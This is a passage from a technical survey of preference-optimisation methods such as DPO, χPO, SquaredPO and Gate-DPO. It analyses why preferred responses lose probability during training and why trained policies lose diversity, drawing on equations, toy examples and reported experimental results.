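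### Chi-squared regularisation and SquaredPO

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting. They add a chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a response becomes far more probable than it was under the reference policy. The resulting method, χPO, replaces $\log t$ in the DPO loss with $t+\log t$, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. If $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is 1 and the worse response keeps its reference probability, the better response becomes 8.8 times as probable as before under χPO, compared with 22,000 times under DPO. Huang and colleagues also prove that χPO needs data covering only the policy it is compared with, rather than every possible policy.

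SquaredPO, introduced by Pipano and colleagues, aims to address the fall in the probabilities of seen responses. The limit of $1/e$ is the value of $t$ at which $t\log t$ is lowest, and for χPO's divergence the limit is 57%. SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so the restricted penalty no longer favours lowering seen responses below their reference probabilities. Its loss replaces $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$, which changes very quickly as a probability falls. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO reaches a loss of 0.01 on one pair only when the odds of the better response over the worse have grown by a factor of about $10^{200}$. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the worse response falls to about 1% of its reference probability and the better one is unchanged.

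Neither change fully determines the optimum. In the form that Pipano and colleagues use, both losses still fall toward zero as the probability of the worse response approaches zero, when the preference label is certain. Solutions in which both responses become very improbable also remain. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition on $f$ is necessary to prevent such falls, but that they have not proved it sufficient.

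They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with all three methods and compared the results with the starting model, using GPT-4 as judge.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage that longer training caused under DPO, but it barely improved on the starting model. After one pass, the three methods had nearly identical scores on general chat benchmarks. All the runs used $\beta = 0.01$, a common setting for DPO that nobody tuned for SquaredPO, and trained only small adapters inside the model. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared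 with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

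## Why preferred responses lose probability during training

DPO often makes the preferred responses in its training data less probable. The main cause is that the model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so a training step that lowers the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training, even though the loss also falls. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

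### When a fall is expected

Some displacement occurs even when DPO works perfectly. Suppose the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. Averaged over preferred and rejected responses together, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is never positive. If training widens the average gap between preferred and rejected responses by $m$, the preferred ones change by $m/2 - \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. They fall on average whenever the divergence exceeds half the gain in the gap.

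In the running example, preferred responses can lose probability even when the policy is exactly the target. With all three pairs equally common, the average log-probability of the preferred responses rises by 0.10 at $\beta = 1$ but falls by 0.23 at $\beta = 0.5$, where the policy gives the best response 87% of the time. This displacement is benign because the lost probability goes to the best response.

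### One gradient step

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ with respect to the parameters. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C = \eta\beta c$ and $c = \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),$$

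$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The term $\|g_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of pushing the preferred response up. The inner product is the side effect of pushing the other response down, which also changes the preferred response because the two share parameters. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. Subtracting the other response's change from the preferred response's change gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, so the gap between the responses never shrinks, whatever happens to each of them.

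The preferred response loses probability when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2$. In terms of the angle between the gradients, this means

$$\cos(g_w,g_l) > \frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}.$$

The preferred response can therefore lose probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, however similar the two gradients are. If the rejected gradient is twice as long, a cosine similarity above 0.5 between them is enough for this to happen. When the preferred response has the longer gradient, both responses can gain probability, which is a problem if the rejected one is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often the longer of the two.

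Displacement from a single pair depends on this sharing. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a model in which each response has its own score and the scores have nearly perpendicular gradients. For one pair at $\beta=1$, their update formula implies

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\propto 1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

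which is never negative. A preferred response can then fall only if other pairs for the same prompt raise something else more, as happens to response 1 in the running example.

Ma and colleagues justify their assumption on the grounds that random directions in a large parameter space are almost perpendicular. But the two responses in a preference pair are not random, since they answer the same prompt and often use the same words. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured the inner product for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found it positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs.

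A different explanation is based on the size of the loss's derivatives. The derivative with respect to the probability of the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$ times as large as the derivative with respect to the probability of the preferred one. Ma and colleagues, as well as Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO therefore concentrates on suppressing rejected responses as they become rare. But this ratio largely results from differentiating with respect to probabilities rather than log-probabilities. A parameter change alters a probability by $\pi_\theta(y)$ times its effect on the log-probability, and this factor cancels the ratio. In the parameter update, $g_w$ and $g_l$ have equal weight, however rare the rejected response is. Any imbalance has to come from the lengths and directions of these gradients.

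### Shared words

Two responses that differ in a single word show where the overlap comes from. Before that word, the contexts are identical, so DPO's upward push on the preferred response cancels its downward push on the other. At the differing word, DPO raises the probability of the preferred choice and lowers that of the other. After it, both responses continue with the same words, which DPO pushes up in the preferred response and down in the other. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model gives these later words higher probability after the preferred choice. Under this assumption, the downward push is stronger, and the shared words lose probability in both contexts.

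Suppose a shared token has probability 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.6 after the rejected one, only one other token could appear in its place, and updates carry over fully between the two contexts. One step then changes the shared token's log-probability in the preferred response by about $-0.06C$. If the two differing words started out equally likely, the preferred word's log-probability rises by about $1.0C$. Seventeen such shared tokens are therefore enough to lower the probability of the whole preferred response, even though the model has learned to favor the preferred word.

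Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a sentiment task. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer gained probability. It lost probability when both answers ended with the same words, and lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the differing words had a negative cosine similarity, while those of some shared words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

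### Token vectors and hidden embeddings

Single-token responses can lose probability too, for a different reason. Razin and colleagues show that a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Since a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state, the step raises the score of every token whose vector points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

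For example, suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", using the invented two-dimensional vectors below. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (−1, 0), which is also the vector for "Yes". The last column shows what happens when the hidden state moves one unit in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
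| Never | (2, 1) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But most of the probability that "No" lost went to its opposite. Training also moves the token vectors, which raises the probability of "No", so that probability falls overall only if the hidden state's movement has a larger effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states just before each token of the preferred response, and let $H_l$ be the same sum for the rejected response. Then

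$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients, because the gradient with respect to the token vectors is a sum of hidden states, each combined with the model's prediction error at that position. The exact formula gives each pair of positions a coefficient that depends on these errors. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in real models and set them all to one, so computing the score takes only one forward pass over the data.

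The simplified score is always zero for single-token responses, because $H_w$ and $H_l$ are then the same hidden state, so it cannot explain the "No" and "Never" example. It also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because almost all inner products between hidden states are positive. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version to filter data.

### The squeezing effect

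Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, followed a range of responses during DPO and found that none of them gained probability. They explain where the probability went by looking at what happens when training pushes down a single token $y_l$. If a step of size $\varepsilon$ acts directly on the scores, it raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. After normalisation, the log-probability of each other token $y$ changes by

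$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\varepsilon\Big(\pi(y)+\pi(y_l)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2\Big).$$

The sum of squares is large when the model is confident, so only very probable tokens gain. The table shows the changes for four tokens, depending on which one training pushes down.

| Probability of token | Change when pushing down the 0.01 token | Change when pushing down the 0.90 token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.10ε | −0.01ε |
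| 0.05 | −0.75ε | +0.14ε |
| 0.04 | −0.76ε | +0.13ε |
| 0.01 | −1.79ε | +0.10ε |

When training pushes down a rare token, every token except the most likely one loses probability. This is called the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the model is confident and the rejected response is already unlikely. Pushing down the most likely token instead spreads its probability over the rest.

The squeezing effect helps explain why DPO tends to work better on responses that the current policy generated. Responses from people or other models are often improbable under the policy, so pushing them down causes more squeezing. Ren and Sutherland also found larger falls in probability after longer supervised fine-tuning, which usually makes a model more confident. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links the same effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses that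 the model already ranks low. DPO's weighting factor shrinks for pairs with easy negatives, but often not enough to prevent squeezing.

When both responses are single tokens and training acts directly on the scores, the push on the preferred token exactly cancels the squeeze. This cancellation fails in longer responses because the model predicts their tokens in different contexts once the responses diverge. Gradient entanglement then gives the condition under which the preferred response loses probability, and the CHES score estimates how close a particular pair comes to meeting it. Squeezing explains where the lost probability goes and why unlikely rejected responses are risky. In the table, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the scores is 1.79 for the rarest token and 0.01 for the most likely one. Improbable rejected responses therefore tend to have long gradients, which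 the entanglement condition requires.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes squeezing in terms of curvature. Lowering a response's probability makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. To reduce squeezing, the paper proposes an optimiser that discourages movement in those directions.

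### What gained probability

Razin and colleagues first studied displacement in a simple setting where each prompt contained a statement and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts.

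| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | yes, Yeah |
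| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The size of a fall in probability does not reliably show how harmful it is. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but mainly to variants of the same word that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The harmful shifts occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO and with models that had not undergone the initial fine-tuning.

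They then tested whether the CHES score predicts displacement in ordinary preference data. They took subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback and another dataset, AlpacaFarm, at five points in the range of scores, and trained a model on each. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every model. Preferred responses gained probability in the subsets with the lowest scores and lost a great deal in those with the highest. All the subsets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

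Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states, and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. *Smaug* (2024) had reported that displacement occurs especially in datasets where edit distances are low. The two findings are compatible because a shared ending can lower the preferred response's probability, as Yuan and colleagues showed, even if edit distance is a poor way to rank pairs in a varied dataset.

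Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to each request. If only one was a refusal, the researchers labelled it as preferred; otherwise, they used a reward model to choose between the two. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had instead fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

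The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one, and some of the probability went to answers that complied. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

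Filtering the data prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The refusal rate then rose more than it did when they kept all the data and added a likelihood term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Training on human-labelled pairs of clearly different responses also avoided displacement.

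However, filtering discards most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that similar pairs still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It then moves the model in a direction estimated from these checks, without applying a loss like DPO's to the similar pairs. They report that ComPO achieves better length-adjusted win rates than existing direct methods on several model families.

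### Measurements from 2026

In recent measurements, displacement varies widely between models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compared log-probabilities after DPO with those of the reference policy. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.4, and probability moved toward the tokens that were already most likely. On the same data, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred responses became more probable.

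Some reports of displacement describe a fall from an earlier peak. In *ACPO* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B, a model that takes images and text, on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to about −25. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward of +2 means that a typical preferred response was still about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as under the reference policy. The decline therefore does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement.

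The decline may still matter. DPO lowered the model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that are not in an image, from 88.5 to 86.9. ACPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses less strongly once the gap is large enough, kept the preferred reward near +10 and raised the score to 89.2. Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to the decline in the preferred reward. They may be right, but ACPO changes how training treats both responses, so the comparison doesn't show that the decline caused the lower score.

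Keeping the probability of preferred responses stable does not prevent other damage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained small adapters in Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised DPO loss and an added likelihood term. The probability of preferred responses barely changed, and more than 96% of the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from pushing rejected responses down. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on a routing task with five possible labels, but by only 0.6 points on extracting fields from text. Neither task appeared in the preference data. Yuan did not train a model without the likelihood term, so the experiment can't show whether the term reduced the damage.

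### Whether displacement shows that the policy class is too small

Earlier researchers suggested limited model capacity as one cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments are strong evidence that displacement can occur without it. Llama-3-8B already gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 before DPO, and training only had to make "No" less probable. Further supervised training on "Yes" would be expected to do that, so suitable parameters almost certainly exist. DPO reached different parameters because its loss is equally low for many policies, including some in which both responses become rare.

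A toy experiment by Yan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a three-layer network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the responses never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen responses. With only four possible inputs, a network of ordinary width can represent any set of probabilities for the responses. Displacement was milder when both the preferred and rejected responses started out fairly probable, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's account.

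Sharing parameters is different from having too few of them. A network with far more parameters than it needs can still have overlapping gradients at its current parameter values, even if other values would produce the target policy exactly. Mouiche and Bahi's results also give little support to a simple effect of size, since LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B are about the same size but behaved very differently on the same data.

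A small policy class can still cause displacement, as happens to the best response in the running example with the tenfold imbalance. Comparing the policy's fitted preferences with the true ones helps to identify this case. In the example, the restricted policy predicts that response 2 beats response 1 only 31% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. If a trained model matches the true preference probabilities and its preferred responses have still lost probability, a small class is not needed to explain the loss. Real datasets rarely contain enough labels per pair to check this.

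### Changing the update

SquaredPO tries to prevent displacement by changing the divergence behind the loss. Other remedies keep the basic form of DPO and change how strongly each response affects the update. Yuan and colleagues give a general formula for such methods. If $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the weights on the two gradients, the preferred response gains probability to first order when

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2.$$

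Under DPO, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1. Raising it allows more overlap before the preferred response starts to fall.

| Method | Change to the loss | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1 |
| Likelihood term | adds λ times the log-likelihood of the preferred response to the objective | 1 + λ/(βc) |
| DPO-Positive | adds a penalty of strength λ when the preferred response is below its reference probability | 1 + λ/β while the penalty applies |
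| DPO-Shift | multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a constant f below 1 | 1/f |
| Gate-DPO | multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor g that shrinks as the response becomes unlikely | 1/g |

As the gap widens during training, $c$ shrinks toward zero and the ratio grows, so a likelihood term increasingly dominates and training turns into ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. This works well if the preferred responses are worth imitating, but not if they are only the better of two poor answers. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses consistently gained probability with four methods that support them directly, including DPO-Positive, while both responses lost probability with plain DPO.

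DPO-Positive acts only when a preferred response falls below its reference probability, so it interferes less with pairs that are training normally. But its ratio is finite, so a large enough overlap can still lower the response's probability. *Smaug* reports that DPO-Positive outperformed DPO on a wide range of datasets and tasks, including data with high edit distances, where the paper's explanation of displacement applies less. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than preventing displacement.

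DPO-Shift usually makes a smaller change. At $f = 0.95$, the tolerated overlap rises by only about 5%. Yang and colleagues prove that, to first order, the difference between the effects of one DPO-Shift step and one DPO step on the preferred log-probability is proportional to $1-f$ times the gradient overlap. When the overlap is positive, lowering $f$ therefore helps the preferred response more, but it usually makes the model worse at separating the responses. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, and report that DPO-Shift can beat DPO on MT-Bench with only a slight loss of preference accuracy.

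Gate-DPO applies a stronger correction, but only where squeezing is likely. In one version, $g$ depends on the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With Mouiche and Bahi's settings, $g$ is 0.99 when that mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Another version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and never reduces $g$ below 0.44. The table compares several methods on Pythia-410M. Cal-DPO is a variant that pulls implicit rewards toward fixed targets, and extended fine-tuning is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which changes the supervised training before DPO. All figures are changes in log-probability from the reference policy, except the gap, which is the change in the preferred log-probability minus the change in the rejected one.

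| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | −3.9 | 8.9 |

DPO-Shift barely helped in this test, while gating reversed the fall in the preferred responses' probability but made the gap between preferred and rejected responses about 40% smaller. Gating also raised the preferred responses above their reference probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. However, Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, and IPO removed most of the fall, which suggests that a finite target for the gap accounts for much of the benefit. The evidence that gating improves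 the responses themselves is weaker. Two GPT models acting as judges preferred the gated versions 52% to 69% of the time, on only 30 prompts.

These remedies also move the optimum. Doubling both probabilities in a pair lowers the DPO-Shift loss but leaves the DPO loss unchanged. DPO-Shift therefore favours policies that keep both responses probable, but the constant $\beta\log Z$ no longer cancels, so the target policy generally stops being the minimiser even when the model can represent it. DPO-Positive has a similar drawback. In the running example, the target policy correctly lowers the probability of response 1, and DPO-Positive would penalise that decrease whenever response 1 was the preferred response in a pair.

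## Loss of diversity in the trained policy

Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on a few kinds of response. It can happen because the target policy is itself concentrated, because the policy class cannot represent a diverse target, or because developers train in repeated rounds, where each trained policy generates the next round's response pairs or becomes its reference policy. The training path can add to the collapse, for example through the squeezing effect. When the policy class is too small, DPO can also produce a policy whose responses are varied but rarely good, rather than a collapsed one.

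### A concentrated target policy

When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the target policy's odds between them are the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an 80% preference becomes odds of about a million to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, and give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how the odds depend on $\beta$ and the strength of the preference.

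| Share who prefer the better response | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 80% | 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum and colleagues argue that even when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal policy almost always picks the same one. This is right at $\beta = 0.01$ but overstates the effect at $\beta = 0.1$, where a 51% preference produces odds of only 1.5 to 1.

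If 20% of people really prefer the other response, this concentration harms them because the policy almost never produces it. But if the minority labels are mistakes, choosing the majority response removes errors. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the helpfulness and harmlessness data used by Slocum and colleagues, who acknowledge that much of this disagreement may be noise.

The reference policy also shapes the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two good responses, whose rewards are 0.75 and 1.0. The reference policy makes the first about 6.7 times as probable as the second. The target gives them equal probability only at $\beta \approx 0.132$. At $\beta = 0.15$, the better response is 0.8 times as probable as the other, at 0.10 it is 1.8 times as probable, and at 0.01 it is about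 $10^{10}$ times as probable. A small $\beta$ can therefore nearly eliminate a response that is almost as good as the best one.

When two responses have equal rewards, the odds between them are the same under the target as under the reference policy, at every $\beta$. The target is therefore no less diverse among correct answers than the reference policy, but it does not make rare correct answers more common. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of collapse too, because they require a diverse policy to give every high-reward response a high probability.

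One of their experiments shows more collapse than this target explains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for each. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The target explains the tendency toward 1, but it would not eliminate 2 unless the base model almost never gave that answer, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. The training path probably contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which the KL penalty only opposes.

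### Five responses and a policy class with one peak

Many explanations attribute mode collapse to reverse projection's tendency to concentrate on part of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out, however, that a flexible enough policy class can match a target with several modes by minimising either the forward or the reverse divergence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, nevertheless blame the reverse divergence for the loss of diversity under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in reasoning models. But in their derivation, GRPO's target puts all its probability on the highest-reward solution, so a policy that matched it exactly would have no diversity under either divergence. Their remedy uses a squared error to pull the policy toward a less concentrated distribution over each group of sampled solutions. It raised a measure of solution quality on hard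 optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. However, the remedy changes the target, so the gain doesn't show that the direction of the divergence caused the loss of diversity.

An example with a restrictive class shows what the projection alone can do. Five responses, numbered 1 to 5, have rewards 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Let $\beta = 1$, and let every policy in the class have a single peak at some position $m$:

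$$\pi_m(i) \propto e^{-(i-m)^2/2}.$$

The reference policy has $m = 3$. The target policy has two peaks, one at each end, so no value of $m$ can produce it. The implicit reward of response $i$ is $(m-3)\,i$ plus a constant, so the policy can favour high-numbered responses or low-numbered ones, but it cannot favour both over the responses in the middle.

When all pairs are equally frequent, the comparisons that response 1 wins push $m$ down as strongly as those that response 5 wins push it up. The loss is convex in $m$, so its only minimum is at $m = 3$, and DPO returns the reference policy. The KL-penalised objective $J$ has a local minimum at that point and rises as the peak moves toward either end.

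| Policy | m | Probabilities of responses 1 to 5 | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, equal frequencies | 3 | (0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24, 0.05) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Peak at response 1 | 1 | (0.57, 0.35, 0.08, 0.01, 0.00) | 2.28 | 0.97 |
| In-class optimum | −0.7 | (0.90, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 3.59 | 1.18 |
| Target policy | none | (0.43, 0.04, 0.06, 0.04, 0.43) | 3.48 | 1.92 |

The in-class optimum, which has a mirror image at $m = 6.7$, is a case of mode collapse. It gives response 1 with 90% probability and almost never gives response 5, which is just as good. DPO does not collapse, but it gives a good response only 11% of the time, compared with 87% for the target, and its most common response is one of the worst.

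The forward projection of the target also stays at $m = 3$, because it matches the target's average position. It covers both peaks with a single broad one, so most of its probability falls in the gap between them.

The DPO result again depends on the pair frequencies. Doubling the frequency of every pair that includes response 1 moves the peak only to about 2.85. But if people compare only responses 1 and 2, the best fit is $m = -1$, which puts 92% of the probability on response 1 and has almost the same $J$ as the in-class optimum. With the same policy class and preferences, DPO can therefore either miss both good responses or collapse onto one of them.

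### Collapse in a restricted sequence model

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) finds a similar contrast in a small model that generates text. Each response is a sequence of three tokens from the set 0, 1 and 2, and it is valid if the first and last tokens match. Valid responses have reward 1 and others 0. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to its valid responses, so it remains diverse even at very small $\beta$, with its probability spread over nine sequences.

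The restricted policy chooses the third token based only on the second, without access to the first. It can still guarantee valid responses by repeating one token throughout. At $\beta = 0.2$, KL-penalised reinforcement learning gave 97% of the probability to the three constant sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gave 97% to the sequence 0, 0, 0. In the same policy class, the forward projection of the valid responses kept far more variety, but only 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than the base model's 35%.

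The objective weights each gain in validity by $1/\beta$ relative to the KL divergence, so when $\beta$ is small, a policy with slightly more valid responses scores better even if it has lost nearly all its variety. Dymetman argues that language models face the same problem, since memorising one correct answer is easy but reproducing the base model's full spread of correct answers is hard. This is plausible, but he presents it as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

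The restriction is not the only cause of the collapse in Dymetman's experiment. When he let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the policy class contained the target, yet gradient ascent from the base model still produced a collapsed policy at small $\beta$. Diversity can therefore be lost either because the class cannot represent the target or because training does not reach a diverse optimum that the class contains.

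### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often repeat preference training, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses and sometimes making that model the new reference policy. Chen and colleagues' results on sampling and ranking concern a single round, but they also study what happens over many. In their model, the reference policy in round $t$ is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, so a larger weight $\alpha$ keeps the reference closer to the current policy $\pi_t$. A fraction $\lambda$ of the compared responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source.

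Let $L_t$ be the log-odds of one response over another after round $t$, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ their log-odds under the original reference policy. For an unrestricted policy, one round gives

$$L_{t+1} = \alpha L_t + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta s_t}{\beta}.$$

For IPO, $\Delta s_t$ is the difference in average win rate. For DPO, it is the difference in fitted reward. If it stays constant and $\alpha < 1$, the log-odds approach

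$$L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta s}{\beta(1-\alpha)}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's fitted difference equals the true difference in every round, regardless of the sampling. In the earlier example of an 80% preference, with $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the odds stay at 4 to 1 over any number of rounds if the reference policy never changes. If $\alpha = 0.9$, they approach about a million to one. If each trained policy becomes the next reference policy, so that $\alpha = 1$, the odds are 16 to 1 after two rounds and about a million to one after ten. Ten such rounds have the same target as a single round with $\beta$ ten times smaller.

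Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for IPO when preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity. With $\alpha = 1$, from some round onward, the policy's entropy falls every round, and the probability of the best response approaches 1. With $\alpha < 1$, the policy keeps some probability on other responses but becomes more concentrated as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ increases. They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

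Mixing in responses from a fixed source does not prevent this concentration, because the formula above divides the advantage by $1-\alpha$ even at $\lambda = 0$. Chen and colleagues add that the original reference policy hardly matters after many rounds, because each round dilutes its influence. This is true when $\alpha = 1$, or when the accumulated advantage is much larger than $L_{\text{ref}}$. For $\alpha < 1$, however, $L_{\text{ref}}$ remains undiminished in the limit, so a reference policy that strongly favours a worse response can still prevent collapse onto the best one.

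Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate instead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. If the current policy mostly gives A, the new comparisons favour C, because C beats A. The next policy then gives more of C, which favours B. A large enough step overshoots each time, and the policy never settles. With uniform original policies, Chen and colleagues prove that this happens near the uniform policy whenever

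$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

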